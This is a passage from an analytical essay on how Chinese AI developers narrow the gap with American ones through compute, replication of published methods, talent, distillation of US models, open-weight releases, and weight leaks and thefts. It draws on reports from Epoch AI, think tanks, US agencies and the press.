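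A short lag through four years of controls is therefore weaker evidence against the compute claim than it looks. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap between the United States and China has not changed much, and that this is why the capability gap has not changed much either. The controls may have stopped China from narrowing the compute gap, or smuggling and rental may have made the controls nearly irrelevant. Epoch AI expects the compute gap to grow in the next few years, as American companies build data centres with millions of chips.

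The effect of export controls on China is hard to measure because there is no China without controls to compare it with. The rules also changed almost every year, and their effects came slowly because companies could keep using chips they already had. The controls may also have strengthened the effort they were meant to slow, as Horowitz and Kahn warned. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips and distillation. This framing is sensible, but estimating the size of each part requires the same missing comparison.

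The November 2026 rule could provide a better test, although it came during a crackdown on distillation. If chips are the main constraint, the developers that rented most of their compute abroad should slow down most. If distillation matters more, the developers that relied most on American models' answers should slow down most. Researchers would need to know how much each company rented and distilled, which the companies have little reason to reveal.

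### Compute for training and compute for serving users

Training a large model takes thousands of closely connected chips for weeks or months, but a company can serve users from many separate sites. The November rule may therefore hinder training more than serving, since a Chinese company could serve users by renting from several unconnected data centres that each stay below the limit.

Even training remains possible on a modest scale. A company with exclusive use of 750 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months, since the H800 was about as fast as the H100 apart from its interconnect. The resulting model's capabilities would be at least two years old.

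According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese developers will probably keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. They can train on Chinese chips, but at a higher cost. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim and others.

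A shortage of chips for serving customers can hold back training indirectly, because a developer that turns customers away has less revenue to spend on its next model. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, though low prices could also explain the gap. Releasing a model openly eases the shortage, since foreign customers can run it on their own machines, but it also makes the model harder to charge for.

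A country's total compute is a poor guide to what any one developer can train. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to purposes other than frontier AI. A government that wanted a frontier model badly enough could move chips from those purposes to a single developer, so a country's usable supply depends partly on its government's motives.

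## Testing access to knowledge: talent, replication and distillation

Chinese developers have stayed closer to the frontier than a tenfold gap in compute would predict. They may be making up part of the difference with knowledge, such as which designs work, how to keep a large training run from failing, and what a good answer looks like. A developer can work this out alone, read about it, hire people who know it, or train on a stronger model's answers. If access to knowledge determines who catches up, developers who gain it should advance quickly, and developers with plenty of chips but little experience should struggle.

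### How other developers matched GPT-3

In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and kept its weights private. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models to find out how other developers had caught up.

DeepMind was the quickest and had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Meta took 23 months to produce OPT-175B, the first deliberate copy of GPT-3 whose makers reported success. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to copy GPT-3 but failed.

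Cottier counted a copy as successful if it had the same design as the original and scored within 2 per cent of it on the same tests, but later wrote that OPT-175B probably should not have qualified. Most developers made small changes to published methods and built their own models rather than trying to make an exact copy. Cottier found nine such models that came before OPT-175B.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
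|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

These are Cottier's estimates, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets. The first figure is well above the $4.6 million that Pilz and colleagues give for the same training run, so all such numbers are rough. Much of the fall in cost came from better hardware, because Meta's chips were up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. The work had also become easier because other developers had published their methods and software for training large models.

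Cottier concludes that compute was the main obstacle for developers trying to catch up, followed by expertise. The average project spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, and collecting GPT-3's raw training text probably cost less than $1 million. But a small wage bill does not prove that skilled people were easy to find, and the estimate leaves out the cost of recruiting them.

The amount of compute that skill saves is a better measure of its value. Cottier estimated that a developer with $2 million for compute could have replicated GPT-3 in 2022 if it had the staff and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories. With $10 million, four people could have done it if they had two years' combined experience of training models with at least a billion parameters. The larger budget would have paid for their failed runs and inefficient use of chips. On these figures, a shortage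 of chips harms inexperienced developers most.

Publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up the developers that followed OpenAI more than anything else, including donated compute and free software. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data to build such a model, but according to Cottier, they had not yet realised how useful it would be or how predictably language models improve with scale. OpenAI's announcement gave them a reason to build one, so a simple supply-side explanation does not fit their delay.

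The GPT-3 announcement also showed other developers how to build a similar model. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on scaling, another developer would have needed about six months to make either discovery (with a range of one to 18 months). Secrecy might therefore have delayed other developers by about half a year. OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months, and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for about nine.

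### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI did not publish o1's training method, but DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

DeepSeek published R1's method along with its weights. The training uses problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt earns a reward, r, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

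advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If one of four attempts is correct, that attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others get about −0.6. The program then adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce text like the successful attempt and less likely to produce text like the failures. Learning from rewards for the model's own attempts is called reinforcement learning. DeepSeek introduced this version in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI's preview.

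DeepSeek therefore already had most of what it needed when o1 appeared. It had the training method, and by December it had V3, a strong general model to apply it to. Meta had to train OPT-175B from scratch, which helps explain why GPT-3 took so much longer to match. The news that reasoning models worked was probably valuable in itself. Epoch AI compares such news to the first four-minute mile, which showed other runners that the time was possible. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the basic idea within about two weeks of the announcement. If so, rivals spent most of the time before releasing their own reasoning models on training and testing them.

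Followers have reconstructed secret methods in other fields too. When DeepMind first presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, it revealed only an outline of the system. Within seven months, a small team of academics had built RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80 per cent on a standard test, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, and probably used about half as much compute.

But the leaders can copy as well. Once DeepSeek had published its method, OpenAI and Google could use it with far more chips. Epoch AI also points out that the leader keeps advancing while a follower trains a model with a newly copied method.

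### Know-how that people carry

Training a large model, like running a nuclear plant, probably requires know-how that documents don't capture. Researchers can measure it only indirectly, through a team's experience, what companies pay, and where people move.

Junior research scientists earn roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living. But pay is a poor measure of skill, since it also reflects how much money a company has and how many rivals are bidding for the same people.

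The movement of researchers also seems to favour the leaders. Epoch AI reports that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some researchers leave leading laboratories for smaller ones, such as the French company Mistral, but others move from universities and smaller companies to the richest laboratories. A departure can also create a new leader, as when several researchers who had worked on GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. None of this suggests that China caught up mainly by hiring people from American laboratories, although figures on those who emigrate don't cover researchers who trained in China and never left.

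China's researchers may be its main advantage. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists talent among the resources with which China can rival American developers, and DeepSeek's founder has said that China is short of compute rather than people. In *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand describe visiting Chinese laboratories in April 2026, where they met teams of 200 or 300 researchers, mostly in their mid-twenties, all working to make one model as good as possible.

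Lambert suspects that Chinese laboratories get more out of each dollar than American ones, but cannot say why. The cause might be better-prepared graduates, lower wages or subsidies. Another possible explanation, offered by an engineer at Moonshot, is that catching up costs less than advancing the frontier. If so, Chinese developers would lose much of their efficiency once they reached the frontier.

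American companies that release open-weight models provide some evidence of how much know-how passes only through people. They can buy advanced chips legally, read everything that DeepSeek and Moonshot publish, and study the Chinese models' weights. Yet in December 2026 the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one. Lambert thinks that training a model people want to use takes a lot of institutional expertise, and that these companies are now finding this out. They may also have smaller budgets or different goals, so the comparison is only suggestive. A stronger test would track laboratories before and after they hired experienced people from a leader, and compare how fast their models improved with progress at laboratories that made no such hires.

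### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model in distillation the teacher and the model that trains on its outputs the student.

Distillation originally had a narrower meaning. A language model does not directly choose the next word of a text. It gives every possible word a probability, and the service then picks one. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02. In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match all three numbers by minimising

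loss = −Σ p(w) × ln q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum covers every word. The student thus learns the right answer and also that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne. Outsiders who use a closed model usually see only the word it picked. The loss then shrinks to −ln q(Canberra), and each example carries less information.

The most valuable outputs are usually longer ones, such as worked solutions. Suppose a small model often fails to add fractions. A developer asks a strong model for 1,000 worked solutions, each of which finds a common denominator, converts the fractions, adds them and simplifies the result. Training on these solutions makes the small model more likely to follow the same steps when it sees a new pair of fractions, so it learns the procedure as well as the 1,000 answers. It may still fail at long division,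 which was not in the examples.

The student never receives the teacher's weights, and it must already be a capable model to benefit much. DeepSeek demonstrated this when it used about 800,000 examples to distill R1 into models that Alibaba had already trained. The figures in the table come from Epoch AI's essay. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, and R1 has many more parameters in total.

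| Model | Active parameters | AIME (hard competition maths) | MATH (easier competition maths) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

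The smallest student kept most of its teacher's ability on MATH, the easier test, but lost almost two-thirds of it on the harder one. An analyst who looked only at the MATH column would greatly overestimate what distillation can do.

The compute saved also varies with the test. Epoch AI calculates that distillation let these students reach a given GPQA score with several times less compute for their initial training, and a given MATH score with at least hundreds of times less. It guesses that the saving across a broad range of abilities is several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it. Distilled models may also do worse outside the skills their developers targeted. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, often do badly on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

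Lambert and Brand think distillation matters less than it used to. A developer can use a stronger model's answers early in fine-tuning, when its own model learns by imitating examples, but the strongest abilities now come from the reinforcement learning that follows. One large run can involve 20 to 40 million attempts, and using a frontier model to grade them all would be extremely expensive and slow.

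They add that researchers do not know how to choose a good teacher model. The best open collection of worked solutions comes from QwQ-32B, an old reasoning model from Alibaba. Many people have tried to improve on the collection by using a stronger model, but this has not worked reliably. So a laboratory that collected millions of answers from the best American model would still need considerable skill to benefit from them.

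### The evidence that Chinese developers distil American models

In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its report, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes how distillation has grown from academic experiments into ordinary industrial practice. Chinese companies now sell or use software that automates distillation and employ specialists to prepare the training material.

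Some of the examples are small and openly reported. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents. The plans helped train a smaller model to coordinate the agents.

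A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation lets a team with little compute reuse the answer to one expensive query many times. In January 2026, eight Chinese agencies published a policy package that also supports distillation, as a way to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, though the documents contain no instruction to use American models. Distillation is therefore both a response to the chip shortage and a way to meet domestic demand for small, inexpensive models.

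These documents establish that the practice is widespread, but they do not show that it produced China's best models, since a published experiment with 10,750 examples provides little evidence about how Moonshot trained Kimi K3.

The larger claims come from American companies and officials. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity at about the same time. In June Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba.

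In October, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, combined the two sets of allegations. Its total of at least 44.8 million exchanges matches the sum of Anthropic's two headline figures. The counts for the four companies add up to slightly more, about 45.4 million, because the earlier figure of 16 million was a rounded minimum. SCSP labels all these figures as the provider's allegations rather than verified counts.

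| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Abilities it reportedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning by agents, long tasks |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning by agents, use of software tools |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |

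The number of exchanges does not track the quality of the resulting models. In July 2026 Lambert and Brand ranked Moonshot as one of the two best Chinese developers of open models, ahead of Alibaba, which had about eight times as many exchanges. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that DeepSeek in effect used Claude to grade answers during reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could grade less than 1 per cent of the attempts in a run of 20 million. The counts have large gaps, because they cover different periods and include only the activity that one American provider, Anthropic, noticed.

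The US government made the broadest accusation in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation named the same four companies, along with StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development and said that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

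The agencies list a dozen American models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, including GPT-5. But R1 came out in January 2025, seven months before GPT-5. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek updated both during 2025. As written, the list cannot explain the original R1, the model that first alarmed American policymakers.

The Chinese side has said fairly little about the details of the allegations. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* covered the February allegations. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer questions about the September ones, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). However, when *Nature* reviewed DeepSeek's R1 paper in 2025, the company's researchers told reviewers that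 R1 had not learned from reasoning examples produced by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model could have contained AI-generated text.

China's foreign ministry called the September accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to "technological self-reliance". A US official told Reuters that Chinese officials at a July meeting in Chengdu had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the American campaign reflects unease about China's advances, especially its open-source models.

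Distillation itself is common and legal. Anthropic says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The companies object to customers using their models' outputs to train competing models, which their terms of service forbid. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, describes such training as a breach of contract.

### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

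A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, because the official's view supports new restrictions on Chinese companies and the other view protects those companies' reputations.

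American officials also argue that distillation has limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that developers who build on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us." A student model can surpass its teacher if its developer adds enough reinforcement learning of its own. But a company that depended entirely on distillation would have no better model to learn from once it reached the frontier.

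Rough arithmetic can support either view of how much distillation matters. The model of Pilz and colleagues predicts a 22-month lag for a tenfold compute gap, about 15 months more than Chinese developers' average lag. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every T = 6.5 months, and distillation cuts that compute to a third, it saves T × log₂ 3, or about ten of those 15 months. That would make distillation the main reason for the catch-up, as the US official believes. But DeepSeek's researchers reportedly expected to fall only three to six months further behind if they lost all access to American models, which would mean distillation explains less than half of the 15 months.

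The timing does not fit the official view well. SCSP used approximate readings from Epoch AI's index to put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine in November 2025. The three agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing came before the period they describe, and the gap widened during the campaigns' first year. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, though. Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. American developers may also have sped up in 2025, which would have widened the gap even if distillation was helping their rivals.

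A benchmark score reflects the combined effect of everything a developer did. SCSP, which is alarmed about distillation, concedes that benchmarks alone cannot separate China's own progress from what it gained through distillation. Just Security, which argues for sanctions, also accepts that outsiders can hardly measure the benefit.

There may be no single figure for distillation's share of a model's gains, because distillation helps skilled developers more. Suppose a developer's model would score 100 with neither better engineering nor distilled data, 110 with better engineering alone, 105 with distilled data alone, and 125 with both. Distillation then adds five points without the better engineering and 15 with it. The larger figure is the relevant one for an official who wants to know what cutting off access would achieve today, since Chinese developers already have the engineering. A historian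 who credits them with independent progress could defend using the smaller one.

A controlled experiment could measure the effect directly. Lambert and Brand describe its main comparison, which would change only the teacher model. One copy of a model would learn from, say, ten million tokens of the latest Claude's output, and another from the same amount of output from an open model two generations older. A third copy, with no teacher, would provide a baseline. All three would then go through the same reinforcement learning, to see whether any early advantage lasted, and take private tests that their developers could not have trained them for.

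Brand does not expect a Chinese company to publish such a study, because the company would have to reveal how it obtained the American outputs. But American laboratories could run one. They can use their own models as teachers without breaking anyone's terms, and they know roughly how many exchanges they detected and on what subjects. Anthropic could train a model about the same size and quality as a Chinese competitor's, once with that material and once without it.

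Without an experiment, researchers could test whether distillation drove the catch-up by comparing progress across abilities. If it did, each Chinese developer should have gained most in the abilities it reportedly sought from American models. Kimi K3 fits this pattern, since Moonshot reportedly concentrated on agents and tools, and the model was much closer to the frontier in coding than in advanced mathematics. But customers also pay for coding and agents, so Moonshot would probably have worked hardest on them anyway. It would be more convincing to compare a Chinese company that had sought a valuable ability from an American model with a similar company that had not.

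## Testing the transfer of weights: open release, leaks and theft

A developer that obtains another company's weights can skip training and the compute and expertise it requires. An explanation of open release has to account for why a developer would give away something so expensive. For leaks and theft, the owner's defences and the recipient's motive matter more. Open release has already given many companies models close to the frontier, but there is no public evidence that anyone has obtained such a model through theft.

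### Why developers publish their weights

A developer that publishes its weights lets competitors sell the same model. It still comes out ahead if

G > S

where S is the sales it loses and G is everything it gains in return, such as users, recruits, investors and damage to a rival's business. S is largest for the company with the best model and the most paying customers. Leaders should therefore keep their weights private, followers should publish, and followers should become less generous as they catch up. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* takes a similar view, treating differences in openness as a sign that developers hold different beliefs about costs and revenue.

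Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes how Chinese developers benefit from releasing their weights. Open release put Alibaba's Qwen models into workflows around the world, and some of those users may later buy Alibaba's cloud services. Chinese start-ups learned from the attention DeepSeek received in 2025 that an open release attracts investors and talent. Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies' high prices.

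A shortage of chips for serving users is another reason to publish weights. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its computing power, according to Scientific American. It published the weights later that month. Moonshot had promised them from the start, so the shortage did not prompt the decision, but a company with so few chips could probably see the shortage coming. Tencent Tech's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成* counts more than ten outside providers of K3, many of which run it on their own machines.

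### Do these suppliers behave like nuclear suppliers?

Kroenig found that states share nuclear technology when doing so constrains a rival more than it endangers the state that shares it. A commercial version of this idea fits AI developers fairly well, because a free model most harms companies that charge for a similar one.

Meta earns its money from advertising. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2024 that publishing the Llama models did not undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for a company that sells access to models. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system. A free Llama limited what OpenAI and Google could charge, whether or not Meta intended that. A year later, though, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

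OpenAI does sell access, so it has much more to lose by releasing weights. It published no language model weights between GPT-2 in 2019 and August 2025, when it released two models called gpt-oss. The larger one performed about as well as o4-mini, a small reasoning model from April of that year. Releasing it cost OpenAI few sales, and the model customers would pay most for, GPT-5, came out two days later and stayed closed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wanted the world to build on an open AI system made in the United States, which suggests that competition from China was part of the motive for releasing gpt-oss.

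Amazon's motive is harder to judge. It rents out computers on an enormous scale, so it can earn money from a free model whenever a customer runs it on Amazon's machines. This would explain why Amazon released Ergo, but it is an inference from Amazon's business, and the company has not stated it as a motive. Ergo also competes with the Claude models that Amazon resells.

The strategic version of Kroenig's theory, in which the rival is a state, fits only the Chinese developers, whose main competitors are American and whose government is a rival of the American one. Even there it fits only in part, because a developer that publishes weights cannot choose who receives them, as a nuclear supplier can. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers with links to the army had adapted a Llama model for military use, which Meta's terms forbade. Chinese developers have likewise supplied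 American companies with useful models. Shared enemies, which matter so much in Kroenig's account, are therefore very little help in explaining who receives published weights.

They may still help explain why a government permits publication. Because one willing supplier can supply everyone, the competition among suppliers that Gheorghe describes matters even more for AI than it did for reactors.

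### The House report on Chinese open-weight models

In a joint report published on 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China called open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy to make the world dependent on Chinese models. During their seven-month investigation, the committees requested documents from three American companies, received classified briefings and consulted AI developers.

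Their evidence that American companies use the models is detailed. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the three cases:

- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on computers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding product Cursor, on a Moonshot model. This became public only after an independent developer recognised the original.
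- DoorDash has put 25 families of Chinese models to more than trivial use, which it defines as spending at least $5,000 on computing and serving.

Chinese models also accounted for 41 per cent of downloads over a year on the leading website for open models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one company may download a model hundreds of times while another downloads it once and serves millions of customers. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer, which is one reason the spread is hard to track. The committees do not appear to accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that none of them immediately responded to a request for comment.

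The chairmen support the claim about strategy by citing an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They add that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute help the leading developers bear heavy losses.

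This is good evidence that the Chinese state approves of open release and helps to pay for it, but weaker evidence that the state caused it. Alibaba published its first Qwen weights in August 2023, and Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* recalls that for a long time China had very little policy on the role of open-source AI. To its author's knowledge, no senior leader had discussed the subject publicly before July 2026, when President Xi Jinping endorsed open source at a conference in Shanghai. But Webster traces Xi's wording to a 2017 national AI plan, so the general idea is older than the models.

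Webster also points out that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights at any time, so it has at least tolerated every release so far. The dates fit better with the government first tolerating releases and then encouraging them than with companies carrying out a government plan.

The report's authorship is another reason for caution. Its two chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, are Republicans, and they announced it in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) under a headline about China trying to get American companies "addicted". Some of the evidence is in a classified annex that outsiders can't check. The facts about Airbnb and DoorDash are no less reliable for this, since they came from the companies themselves, but the word "deliberate" goes beyond what those facts can establish. The committees also found that companies chose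 the models for ordinary commercial reasons: price, performance and the freedom to customise them.

### Licences that charge large users

The chairmen write that the "monetization phase has begun", meaning that Chinese developers attracted users with free models and are starting to charge. The licences have indeed changed. Willison (2026) explains that when Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July 2025, it added one condition to a very permissive licence, requiring the largest commercial users to display the model's name. For Kimi K3, Moonshot also requires a separate agreement with any company that sells the use of models as a service if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months from all sources, including those unrelated to Kimi.

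Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls this limit "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Companies that run K3 only for internal purposes are exempt. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) compares the terms of five Chinese developers in August 2026. MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard licences that allow almost any use.

| Developer | Model | Terms |
|---|---|---|
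| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Separate agreement for hosting companies with revenue above $20 million |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | Separate agreement for large platforms; the smaller Qwen3.8-27B stays under Apache 2.0 |
| MiniMax | M3 | Revenue limit of $20 million; the earlier M2.7 had banned all commercial use |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | MIT licence, but DeepSeek raised the peak-hour price of its own service by 350 per cent |
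| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT licence |

MiniMax relaxed its terms while Moonshot tightened its own. DeepSeek kept its weights free but charged more for its service, and Alibaba restricts its best model but leaves a smaller one open. If Beijing had directed a switch from attracting users to charging them, the five companies would probably have moved together. Their different choices seem more like separate attempts to find revenue, which fits the prediction that followers become less generous as their models improve.

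Moonshot has the most ambitious plan. It is asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 per cent of their revenue from selling K3, according to Tencent Tech. If a host charged Moonshot's own price of $15 per million output tokens, Moonshot could receive up to $4.50 of that without running the model itself. The talks are at an early stage, and Huxiu finds that such agreements have brought in little revenue so far.

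The commercial explanation does not rule out the strategic one, because a government can subsidise companies that are also chasing profits. Analysts could test which motive was stronger if a company's interests conflicted with Beijing's. If the company kept publishing its best weights at a clear loss, under official pressure, that would support the chairmen's view. If it closed its weights as soon as customers would pay, against Beijing's wishes, that would support the commercial explanation.

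### Beijing's plans to restrict foreign access

In July 2026, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times) reported that Chinese officials had discussed new export limits at meetings involving Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. On 16 October, the government published draft controls on 23 AI technologies. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) explains that the controls would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. The controls could also restrict models with two trillion parameters or more, which include Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max.

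The draft restricts open release much less than these limits suggest. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it would simplify licensing for open-source exports and exempt technology that is already public. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and online services. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account linked to state television, describes the licences for open-source technology as practically immediate. Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) cites the same account as saying that the two companies have already completed the process.

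The public comment period ended on 15 November. If the final rules resemble the draft, they will not stop open release, but officials will learn of each transfer in advance and have a legal way to refuse it. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) similarly concludes that Beijing wants control over how its technology spreads.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to use that power, since the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely. A more likely trigger seems to be a cyberattack on Chinese interests that uses a Chinese open-weight model. A refusal would affect only future models, not the copies of K3 that other companies already hold.

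### Leaks of weights

The best-known leak is of Meta's LLaMA weights in early 2023. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted copies, but more copies appeared. In March the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote software that ran the smaller versions on an ordinary laptop. In June US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risks. Six weeks later Meta published a successor, Llama 2, and allowed commercial use.

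The LLaMA leak helped hobbyists and university researchers a great deal but had little effect on the frontier. OpenAI announced GPT-4, a much stronger model, less than two weeks later. Legal alternatives also arrived soon. By the end of May, a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi had released Falcon-40B, which beat LLaMA on a popular ranking of open models. The leak therefore gave the public this level of capability about three months early.

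Other known cases mattered less. In October 2022, intruders took source code and weights from NovelAI, a small company, and the files soon spread online. NovelAI's image generator was a modified version of Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a compressed copy of a Mistral language model. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak and said the model was old.

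### Thefts and intrusions

The most important prosecution is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The files he copied described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, but contained no frontier model's weights. He began copying them in May 2022, while working at Google, and later founded an AI company in China. Google did not discover the copying until December 2023.

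Two incidents in October 2026 raised concern that model weights could have been stolen. In the first, AI agents run by a security start-up, Cathedral, got into Anthropic's business systems. eSecurity Planet reported that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' details but no weights. In the second, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. Both assurances came from the companies themselves, which had the most to lose by admitting a theft.

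*US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026) describes a separate House investigation, which alleges that China uses smuggling networks and fraud to acquire advanced chips and strengthen its AI. Smuggled chips help a developer train a model, and fraudulent accounts help it distil an existing one, but neither gives it the original weights.

### How theft of weights compares with the Khan network

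A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch company in the 1970s and took designs for uranium centrifuges back to Pakistan. From about 1987, his network sold the technology to other countries. The designs were valuable for decades, but turning them into a weapon took a factory, specialised parts and years of work. Pakistan needed roughly a decade and Chinese help, and Libya never managed it.

The files that Ding took resemble Khan's centrifuge drawings because both describe how to build the machinery that makes the product. A thief who obtained weights would get the product itself and could use it the same day, given enough chips. But its value would fall quickly. If open-weight models reach a closed model's level after four to seven months, a thief gains only that much time over someone who waits for a free equivalent. To stay at the frontier, the thief would have to steal each new generation.

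One reason no theft of weights has come to light may be that waiting for developers to publish strong models is easy and carries no risk. The incentive to steal would grow if developers stopped publishing such models, or if a company kept an unusually dangerous model to itself for a long time.

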